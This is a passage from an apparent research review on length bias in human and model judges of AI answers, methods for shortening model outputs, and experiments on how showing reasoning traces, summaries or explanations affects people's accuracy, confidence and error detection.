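Other studies of model judges have no human ratings for comparison, but they show how much length can matter. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (November 2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four models judge the results. The longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. When the researchers had the summarising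 models revise until nearly every summary was close to a tenth of its article's length, the longer summary's win rate fell to 57%.

When the summaries didn't clearly differ in length, the judges often chose by position. In 24% to 53% of pairs, judges who had to pick a winner chose the same slot even after the researchers swapped the two summaries. This suggests that length had been deciding many close comparisons. It doesn't show whether the judges preferred length itself or the extra information, since shortening a summary usually removes information too.

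The same uncertainty applies to medical answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same question and found that answers twice as long ranked an average of 1.31 places higher, after accounting for which model wrote them. In six-turn conversations, the difference was three places.

### Length or information?

Long answers may win because they contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide an answer's quality into desirability and "information mass". Desirability includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. In their tests, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, answers repeated three times and answers full of broad, unrelated detail both lost to the original more often than they won. Detailed answers beat ordinary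 ones, which beat concise ones.

The results on repetition are hard to explain if the judge simply rewards length. The comparison of detailed and concise answers is less decisive, because the measure of information, conditional entropy, rises along with the word count. To separate the two explanations, researchers need comparisons where they make different predictions:

| Comparison | If raters reward length | If raters reward information |
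|---|---|---|
| An answer and a padded version with no new facts | Padded version wins | Tie, or the original wins |
| A complete answer and one with needed content cut out | Complete answer wins | Complete answer wins |
| Two answers of equal length, one with more relevant facts | Tie | More facts wins |

Soumik (2026) tested five model judges in *Judging the Judges*. For 50 questions, the judges compared an answer with a padded version that was about 2.8 times as long and added no new facts. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, so all three rewarded filler. GPT-4o was neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer at −0.12, a net difference of six pairs. In another 25 pairs, one answer had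 about 60% of its text removed, and the judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases.

Bias towards length therefore depends on the judge. When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it tended to prefer the longer answer. Real long answers usually add information, which the padded ones did not, so GPT-4o may have been rewarding content that human readers did not want.

Judges can also go wrong by preferring the more informative answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. The models were right on more than 65% of the original pairs, and the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of those pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. *Style Over Substance* (2025), which used both crowd workers and model judges, found that answers with factual errors got better ratings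 than answers that were too short.

The evidence on human raters leaves both explanations open. In a statistical model that Jahan and colleagues fitted to human preferences, completeness had a weight of 0.41 and conciseness 0.17. This is consistent with readers wanting full coverage without padding, although conciseness was measured only roughly, by the density of content words. The weak effect of extra length in long French answers is also consistent with this. But Zilinskas and colleagues argue that votes alone cannot distinguish a bias towards presentation from a preference for better answers, and that doing so would require an experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content fixed. Even in such an experiment, raters' choices would measure perceived quality rather than usefulness.

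### When people prefer short answers

Short answers make most sense when the user wants a single fact or a one-line command, or has sent a message too vague to answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) uses these three cases to test for unnecessary text, and cites earlier work in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events. People also often chose the shorter reply in the dataset from Jahan and colleagues, even though it leaves out questions that a single fact can answer.

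A yes-or-no question may also call for a short answer, even when the subject is complicated. In a single example that Hu and colleagues chose to illustrate their argument, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer with more than 500 words of discussion, while the human rater preferred a much shorter one.

People may say they value longer answers even when they only scan them. In one part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 people asked two AI assistants their own health questions, and one assistant tended to write longer answers. Participants often scanned these for the relevant parts, but when asked about length, they tended to say they valued the more comprehensive answers. Yet six preferred the assistant with shorter answers, and only three preferred the other. The assistants also asked follow-up questions differently, so length may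 not explain the choice.

No study here measures how the preference for longer answers varies across a full range of everyday questions. Zilinskas and colleagues compare types of task, from translation to advice, but they look at formatting rather than length.

### Training models to write less

The simplest remedy is to balance the comparisons so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. Singhal and colleagues tried this in 2023. On technical questions, average length fell from 257 tokens under ordinary training to 148, and simulated judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model correctly predicted which answer people preferred only 52.6% of the time. On the conversation data, its scores were still closely correlated with length.

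Correcting for length can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long. An older reward model picked the correct answer far more often when it was the long one. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

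The researchers' remedy changes the reward model's internal activity. They averaged that activity for long correct answers and for short ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. They then removed the component along that direction before the model calculated its score. This narrowed the gap in both kinds of reward model without making them worse at recognising concise correct answers.

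Newer training methods also produce shorter answers. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports a method that limited length more effectively than subtracting a length penalty from the reward. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with length control wrote much shorter answers than one trained for quality alone, and a model judge rated their answers about equally. These results rely on model judges and don't show that people would be equally satisfied with the shorter answers.

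The closest thing to a test with people comes from the chatbot that GPT-6 Astra trained in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Its median answer fell from 519 tokens in the first round to 305 in the second. Voters' ratings, adjusted for length and formatting, put it level with NVIDIA's chatbot in both rounds. Without the adjustment, it trailed by 21 points in the first round and 93 in the second, so NVIDIA's expected share of the votes between them rose from 53% to 63%. The two rounds used different questions, so some of that change may not be due to length.

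## How displayed reasoning affects task performance and self-assessment

Three experiments published in 2026 measured whether seeing an AI's reasoning helped people get answers right, which votes for preferred responses don't measure. In one, people solved problems with an AI's help, and in the other two they judged whether an AI's responses were correct. A summary of the reasoning made people trust the AI more without improving their scores. People who saw a full trace scored lower in one experiment and may have judged slightly better in another. In the one experiment where people estimated their own scores, they overestimated them whatever they saw.

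### Solving problems with an answer, a trace or a summary

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people in the United States ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In one, participants chose which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Participants had to consult an AI chat at least once per problem before giving their own answer, and could send as many messages as they liked. The chat showed 187 participants only the model's answer, 183 a full reasoning trace, and 189 a summary of the reasoning with the answer.

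| Average out of 10 | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |

The models got five of the ten problems right on their own, and all three groups scored higher. People who saw the full trace solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer or people who saw the summary (*p* < 0.001 for both comparisons), although the researchers had predicted that seeing any reasoning would raise scores.

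The summary made no detectable difference. The 95% interval for its effect, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from a loss of about 0.4 problems to a gain of about 0.2. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least on problems like these.

### Overestimating one's own score

Participants in every group thought they had solved about eight problems. Because the full-trace group solved fewer, its members overestimated their scores the most, by 0.7 problems more than the answer-only group (*p* = 0.003). Participants' estimates had almost no relation to their scores, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.10, even though they could earn a 40 pence bonus for estimating their score exactly.

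The choice of problems probably inflated these figures. The researchers kept only problems on which GPT-5 did no better than the much smaller gpt-oss-20b, and they did not tell participants that the AI would be wrong half the time. Someone who usually finds ChatGPT reliable and followed it here would reasonably have expected a high score. That expectation is partly a mistake about the AI rather than about their own ability. But the choice of problems can't explain the difference between the three groups, because they all had the same problems.

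Some of the same researchers also found overestimation in an earlier study. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 LSAT problems with an AI. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which reviews the results, AI help raised scores by about 3 points over a reference level, but participants overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared with AI help.

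People who believe they use AI thoughtfully may be no better at judging their own performance. In the 2026 experiment, participants also rated how much they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI. Those who rated themselves higher were more confident in their answers (a correlation of 0.33) and overestimated their scores slightly more (0.18).

### Measuring confidence with the Brier score

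The overestimate compares two totals. To see how well people judged individual answers, Fernandes and colleagues used the confidence slider that participants set after each problem, and calculated a Brier score:

Brier score = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²

Here *n* is the number of problems, *c* is the participant's confidence on a problem, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if their answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone is 80% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right. Each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.28. If they had been 60% sure of each answer, the score would have been 0.24.

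Someone who leaves the slider at 50% on every problem scores 0.25, however many they get right. All three groups did worse than that on average:

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Average confidence | 81% | 81% | 83% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Average time for the whole study | 43 min | 51 min | 59 min |

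The full-trace group's Brier score was reliably worse than the other two groups'. People who saw the trace made more mistakes, but their average confidence was the same as the answer-only group's. If everyone had set the slider to their group's average confidence on every problem, the three scores would have been about 0.27, 0.32 and 0.29, which accounts for most of the observed gap.

The trace also didn't clearly change how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was between 0.56 and 0.59 in every group.

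### Trust, workload and time

Both kinds of reasoning raised trust by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. They also made the chat seem more interesting and exciting, which researchers call hedonic appeal. When Fernandes and colleagues statistically analyzed possible causes of overestimation, they found that hedonic appeal predicted it and that trust added little after they accounted for hedonic appeal. They suggest that people enjoyed a smooth exchange and took that feeling as evidence that they had done well. But participants rated the chat after estimating their scores, so those who already thought they had done well may have rated it more highly.

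Participants rated workload with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on demands such as effort, time pressure and frustration. Overall ratings did not differ reliably between groups, although the researchers had expected the full trace to feel like the most work. Average frustration was lower among participants who saw reasoning (30 with the full trace and 29 with the summary) than among those who saw only the answer (38). However, about 10% of the full-trace group described the trace as too long or confusing, and one participant asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

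The groups that saw reasoning took longer, but their times are a poor measure of how long they spent reading, because after every problem they rated the reasoning on three additional sliders and could write comments on it. The summary group also took eight minutes longer than the full-trace group, even though it had less to read.

### What else could have lowered scores with the full trace

The full trace came from a different model, and its answer was hidden behind a button. The two models got the same number of these problems right, but they could have differed in how clearly they wrote or how convincing their mistakes looked.

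Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped because it gave participants a chance to think before they saw the answer. That is plausible, but the button may also have hurt by letting participants stop early. A trace often considers several options before settling on one, so participants who didn't press the button might have picked an option that the model later rejected. Participants rarely mentioned the button in their comments.

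The researchers favor the explanation that people let the trace replace their own reasoning. Someone who copied every answer from the model would have scored 5. The answer-only group scored 1.18 above that, and the full-trace group only 0.46 above it. About 35% of the full-trace group described using the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group, though a gap that small could be chance. The scores are consistent with the researchers' explanation, but a less helpful model or a confusing display could also have produced them. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers propose using one model for both the traces and the summaries, and showing each with and without the button.

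The comparison between the answer and the summary has neither problem, because GPT-5 produced both and no button hid the answer. The study's most reliable result is therefore that the summary raised trust and left scores about the same.

### A similar test in which explanations helped

Seeing a model's explanations can improve people's scores on LSAT questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions with GPT-5's answers, six of which were right. The 20 students who saw only the answers got 48.5% of the questions right, and the 20 who also saw GPT-5's explanations got 72.5%. Explanations made students more likely to choose the model's answer when it was right (89%, up from 63%) and to find the right answer themselves when the model was wrong (48%, up from 28%).

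This is hard to reconcile with the finding that summaries made no difference. One reason may be that Cohen and colleagues' answer-only group had more room to improve. Those students scored below the 60% they would have got by copying the AI, whereas Fernandes and colleagues' answer-only group easily outperformed the AI. Cohen and colleagues also paid students for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to study the explanation, while Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus only for an accurate estimate. The texts also differed, and an explanation written for a reader may be easier to use than a summary of a model's working.

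The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 20 students and the study used a single set of ten questions. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from the AI's errors, so one of them may be a copying mistake. Still, the gap of 24 percentage points is too large to conclude from the summary result that explanations never help with verbal logic.

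In another of their experiments, 27 students solved visual pattern puzzles and could revise each answer twice. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw an explanation. The explanation was either text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from a specialised model. The students' confidence stayed flat after they saw the answer and rose after they saw the explanation.

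### Whether medium-length explanations are easier to judge

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, studied a much narrower range of text lengths than Fernandes and colleagues did, from 42 to 150 words. They asked 24 working professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 responses to questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. Each response contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight were correct. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion but left the analysis unchanged. They then sorted the responses into thirds by length.

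| Chance of judging the response correctly (95% interval) | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is wrong | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| Response is right | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

When the response was wrong, participants caught the error about twice as often in medium-length text as in short text. The researchers had predicted that medium length would work best, which makes the result more credible, but the intervals are wide and overlap. A rough calculation from them gives *p* of about 0.02 for medium against short and about 0.07 for medium against long, uncorrected for multiple comparisons.

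The number of questions is a bigger problem than the number of people. Each question came with a single response, so each length covered only about five questions, and just over two of those, on average, had a wrong response. One medium-length response with an obvious contradiction could have produced much of the effect. The statistical model accounts for differences in question difficulty, but it can't separate the effect of length from that of content because no question appears at more than one length. It also doesn't account for some participants being better judges than others, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

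The result is harder to apply elsewhere because the errors appeared only in the conclusion. In these responses, sound analysis pointed to one answer and the last line gave the other, so participants could catch the error by noticing the contradiction. One described a breakdown that "seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Readers can't catch an error this way when a wrong conclusion follows from a wrong step, so the best length for noticing a contradiction might not be the best for checking an argument.

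For these reasons, the advantage of medium-length text is only suggestive. The study gives better evidence that people tend to accept the model's answers. When wrong responses were short or long, participants did worse than chance, with even the top of the interval below 50%.

### Judging exam answers that readers could not check

LSAT and Watson–Glaser questions contain all the information a reader needs to solve them. Palod and colleagues instead wanted to study people who know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer. They recruited high-school graduates and showed them physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Participants judged eight of the AI's answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

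The researchers randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five displays. Four were the displays from the earlier ticket example, with a one-sided post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was correct. The fifth was a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

The published recall is the share of right answers that participants accepted, called *a* in the earlier formula for false trust. Because half the answers were right, the share of wrong answers they accepted, *b*, follows from recall and accuracy:

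accuracy = ½ × [*a* + (1 − *b*)], so *b* = 1 + *a* − 2 × accuracy

With the trace, for example, *b* = 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or about 55%.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 65% | 52% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
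| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Another table in the paper gives the acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these by less than two points.

### Whether traces persuade without informing

Participants in Palod and colleagues' study accepted more answers when they saw a reasoning trace, just as participants in Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning. In Palod and colleagues' study, acceptance of right answers rose by 15 points and acceptance of wrong ones by about 2. In that paper's direct figures, participants accepted 54% of wrong answers with and without the trace. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they lead people to accept more answers whether or not those answers are correct. But if the trace had only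 persuaded, acceptance of right and wrong answers should have risen by similar amounts.

These figures look more like the effect of an informative display, but they don't establish that the trace helped. Every significance test in the paper compares a display with the two-sided explanation, so none tests the trace against the answer alone. A rough calculation from the published rates gives the trace a 7-point advantage in accuracy, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 17. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats each person's eight judgments as independent. The trace may have helped people judge or made no difference, so the data don't support the claim that it was uninformative.

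The claim fits one-sided explanations somewhat better. They raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by about 5. In the main statistical model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (*p* = 0.017). Still, accuracy was a few points higher with one-sided explanations than with the answer alone.

The researchers also write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but their own table shows that it was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%. They suggest in a footnote that participants who saw only the answer knew too little about the subjects to tell whether it was right. This is reasonable, since guessing would give false trust of 50% in this study, but it implies that the other displays gave participants useful information. The differences are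 also small compared with the uncertainty, and the 95% intervals for all five displays overlap.

The best evidence that traces persuaded participants is that they accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful in understanding how the AI reached its answer, and 36% when they didn't. They were also less accurate at judging whether answers were correct when they found the trace helpful (56% versus 67%), so finding a trace helpful was a poor sign that the answer was right. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

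People also rated traces the least helpful of the four kinds of reasoning, finding them helpful 57% of the time, compared with 64% for summaries, 72% for two-sided explanations and 83% for one-sided explanations. But the one-sided explanations came from a different model, so they could not have shown how the original model reached its answer.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Two-sided explanations produced the lowest false trust and the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. In the researchers' main model, people who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging correctly than people who saw both sides (*p* = 0.032). In a simpler comparison, the difference in accuracy was 7.3 points, with an interval that includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0). The researchers ran 15 such tests and reported no correction for multiple comparisons, so this is moderate evidence that two-sided explanations help.

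It is not evidence that they work better than traces. Accuracy was 60.4% for both, and the main model found no difference between them (*p* = 0.93). People who saw a trace were more willing to accept answers of either kind. Whether that is good or bad depends on how often the model is right. Suppose people kept the same habits with other models:

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Accuracy with the trace | Accuracy with both sides |
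|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 54% | 57% |

When a model is usually right, readers who accept its answers more often do better overall. Someone checking a drug dose might still prefer a two-sided explanation, because accepting a wrong answer could do far more harm than rejecting a right one.

Some of the arguments against an answer were generic. In the paper's example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and DeepSeek V3 had to explain why the answer might be wrong. It listed possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry property or forgetting a factor of a half, without identifying one in the solution. An expert could dismiss these quickly, but a reader who can't do the calculation has to guess whether any of them happened. Two-sided explanations might therefore work partly by making people more cautious. However, people also accepted right answers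 more often, which caution alone would not produce.

### Tasks people can check and tasks they cannot

The results so far hint that displayed reasoning helps people more when they can't check it. On LSAT problems, which participants could have worked out for themselves, those who saw the full trace scored lower. On exam problems that were mostly beyond the participants, those who saw it made slightly better judgments. If the trace replaces people's own thinking, it should do the most harm when they could have reasoned well on their own. People who can't solve the problem have less to lose from this, and a confused or hesitant trace may at least give them a reason to doubt the answer.

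Palod and colleagues' study contains a small test of this idea. Before seeing the AI's answer to each problem, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve it.

| Accuracy of judgments | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
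| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer judged most accurately when shown no reasoning, and much less accurately when shown the trace or the two-sided explanation. Those who didn't were more accurate with any kind of reasoning than with the answer alone. This pattern fits the idea, but few people said they knew the answers, and those who did may have differed between groups. The study also included no significance tests on these figures.

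Comparing the three experiments directly is also risky, because Fernandes and colleagues scored people on solving problems, while the other two studies scored them on judging someone else's solution. Explanations improved scores in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, so traces don't necessarily do harm when people can reason for themselves.

The studies show more clearly that people often don't check an answer even when they could. Friedman and colleagues' participants saw both the analysis and the contradictory conclusion but still missed about half to three-quarters of the errors. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, only 21% of people with the full trace and 29% of those with the summary described forming their own view and comparing it with the model's.

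People may check more often when checking takes less effort. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which people could open two passages of evidence with a click. Explanations did not increase overreliance, and participants often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. Everyone had access to the passages, so the study can't show how much difference they made. Fernandes and colleagues propose an experiment to measure this difference, in which people do a single kind of task and can look up the correct answer with one click for only some items.

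## How repetition, backtracking and layout affect readers

Full traces tend to be both long and indirect, so the experiments that compared them with summaries can't show whether readers reacted to the length or the indirectness.

### Forms of indirect reasoning

Suppose someone asks when a meeting ends if it starts at 9:40 and lasts 85 minutes. A direct solution fits on one line: an hour after 9:40 is 10:40, and 25 more minutes makes 11:05. A model can also get there less directly (the wording is invented):

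| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Restating the problem | The meeting starts at 9:40 and lasts 85 minutes, and I need to find when it ends. |
| Re-describing the plan | I'll convert the minutes to hours, then add. So the approach is to convert first and add afterwards. |
| Arguing in circles | I could add the hour first. Or the minutes first. The hour is simpler, but the minutes would work too. Maybe the hour. |
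| Abandoning an attempt | 940 plus 85 is 1025, so 10:25. No, an hour has 60 minutes. I'll count forward instead. |
| Checking the same step again | 10:40 plus 25 minutes is 11:05. Let me check: 10:40 plus 25 minutes is 11:05. Yes. |

Some repetition is useful. Restating the question can show readers that the model misread it, and checking the answer by a different method gives them new evidence, which repeating the same calculation does not.

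In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) looked for problems like these in the reasoning of six models on 100 programming tasks. The models included DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones have since replaced all six. Twenty-one graduate students with computer science backgrounds served as raters, and three of them marked every reasoning step for each task as essential or non-essential.

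| Problem | What it includes | Traces affected, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Restating the problem, re-describing the plan | 140 (23%) |
| Overthinking | Arguing in circles, adding requirements that nobody asked for | At least 61 (10%) |
| Either | | 201 (33.5%) |

The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages, and the figure for overthinking is a minimum because a trace can have both problems. In one redundant trace, the model took ten steps to plan how to download and unpack a file, then used an eleventh to repeat how it would handle errors.

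Arguing in circles was rare. DeepSeek R1 produced two-thirds of the cases, but they made up only 8.33% of its problematic traces, or at most eight of its 100 traces. This implies no more than about a dozen cases across all six models. In one case, a model that had to count the brackets in a table went back and forth over whether to search cell by cell or all at once, and over how to write the search pattern.

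Xue and colleagues have no separate category for abandoned attempts or repeated checks, but raters could mark an unnecessary check as non-essential. In the paper's worked example, the only non-essential step of the four is a closing checklist.

These figures probably understate how indirect raw traces are. The researchers considered raw traces too long and difficult for people to rate, so they told every model to set out its reasoning in numbered steps. These tidier traces averaged about six steps per task, and raters judged roughly 95% of DeepSeek R1's steps essential. Missing content was also more common than excess content, affecting 44.5% of traces.

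### How readers rated DeepSeek R1's traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific and divided them into four groups of 25. (The paper's introduction gives the total as 125, but its abstract and methods give 100.) Each group rated one kind of text: DeepSeek R1's traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of them, GPT-4o-mini's post-hoc explanations, or "correct traces", which a program assembled from the relevant facts.

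Participants read five questions about overlapping dates, each with the model's answer and a reasoning trace. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a fuller paper on the same study, includes the texts. One question was which position the politician Gilbert Collard held while he was a member of the European Parliament. The R1 trace, about 320 words long, identifies two roles that fit, compares them several times and concludes that he was general secretary of his party. The correct trace, about 40 words long, states that the answer depends on a "during" relation and quotes the fact about his time as general secretary.

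Participants rated the reasoning after each question and their own workload once at the end, all on scales from 1 to 5:

| | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Helped explain the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
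| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The researchers compared the groups with Mann–Whitney tests, which check whether ratings in one group tend to be higher than those in another. R1 traces differed significantly from correct traces on every measure, with *p* between 0.0001 and 0.013. They also differed significantly from summaries and explanations on every measure except mental demand (*p* = 0.055 and 0.21, respectively).

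Some of these figures can't be right. The paper reports the ratings as medians, but each of the 25 participants in a group answered each workload question with a whole number, so a fractional rating can't be a median. Some *p*-values are also too small for the test statistics reported with them. For mental demand, *U* = 194 with two groups of 25 gives a *p* of about 0.02, but the paper reports 0.00036. R1 traces came last on all nine questions, so they were probably harder to read, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

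The ratings measure how clear the reasoning seemed to participants, who were not tested on whether they understood it. The questions about gaps and consistency come closer to measuring plausibility than "faithfulness", the researchers' label for them.

The study also can't separate the effect of indirectness from that of length. In the Collard example, the correct trace has about 40 words, the summary 80, the explanation 200 and the R1 trace 320, and ratings roughly fell as length rose. Length alone explains the ratings less well if each extra word is assumed to have the same effect, because most ratings were about half a point lower for the explanation than for the correct trace, and nearly a full point lower again for the R1 trace. The explanation moves steadily towards its answer and the R1 trace doesn't, so indirectness may account for part of the larger drop. But readers might also tolerate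 length up to some limit and then lose patience.

The workload result differs from Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, where people who saw a full trace reported about the same workload as everyone else. Those participants had to solve law-school admission problems, which probably took most of their effort. Bhambri and colleagues' participants only had to read and rate, so a difficult text could make a bigger difference to their workload.

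### What helps a model may not help a reader

The R1 traces, which readers rated lowest, were the most useful for training other models. Bhambri and colleagues trained four small Llama and Qwen models to answer the same type of question, pairing the correct answers with one kind of text at a time. Training on R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, while the correct traces, which readers liked best, were among the least useful.

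The fuller paper suggests that models don't learn from a trace's meaning the way a reader would. The researchers also trained models on deliberately wrong traces, which cited irrelevant facts but ended in the correct answer. Qwen3-1.7B then got 63.9% of the date questions right, compared with 52.9% after training on correct traces and 60.3% after training on answers alone. On questions from a search engine, however, the same model did better with correct traces (26.3%) than with wrong ones (20.3%).

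Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should treat training text and text for users as separate problems. That seems right, but the results don't show that R1 traces helped because they were hard to read. The traces were also longer and discussed more of the possible answers, which could explain the benefit. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the comparison with readers' ratings used only one kind of question.

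Steps that look redundant to a reader may help the model do its task. When Xue and colleagues told models to solve programming tasks again in fewer steps, cutting 10% to 30% of the steps often did no harm on ordinary tasks. On hard tasks, most models began to fail after a cut of only 10%, though the test included very few of these. In one case, a model that went from seven steps to four did not save the file it had been asked to produce.

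Training on long reasoning traces can also make a model's visible answers less direct. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Ministral 3* that when the French company Mistral added more of these traces to the training of its chat models, scores on science and mathematics tests improved, but the models began to reflect and backtrack excessively in their answers. In the published example, the model solves a problem about number bases, writes "Wait, but let's check another way", and works through it again. The developers judged this unnatural for a general chat model, but they report no test of whether users agreed.

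### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

Layout can add repetition even when the model makes no false starts. If a response lists a plan and then carries it out, readers go through much of the reasoning twice. Lim and colleagues compared this layout with five others, using 27 problems that involved arithmetic, logic or combining several facts. GPT-5 had solved all 27 correctly in every layout. The researchers then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces from nine of the problems.

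The 50 participants were students from courses at the lead researcher's university. Each looked for errors in one problem, which they saw in all six layouts in random order. Only some versions contained an error.

| Layout | Chose it as most helpful | Noticed a planted error | Located the error | False alarms on correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
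| Plain steps | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Subproblems | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| General template, then solution | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

The other five participants saw no difference or weren't sure. The figures for locating errors include only responses that named a particular step. A response of "I cannot determine" counted as noticing an error if the trace contained one, and as a false alarm if the trace was correct.

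Participants noticed more than 90% of the planted errors in every layout. The layouts differed most clearly in how often participants found the faulty step, which was 95% of the time with plain steps and 57% with a plan. A rough calculation gives *p* of about 0.004 for this difference, but it ignores that the same people contributed to both figures.

The evidence against subproblems is much weaker. People located errors about as well with subproblems (90%) as with plain steps. Lim and colleagues emphasise that subproblems produced 2.7 times the rate of false alarms, but there were only five false alarms with subproblems and two with plain steps, which could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.24).

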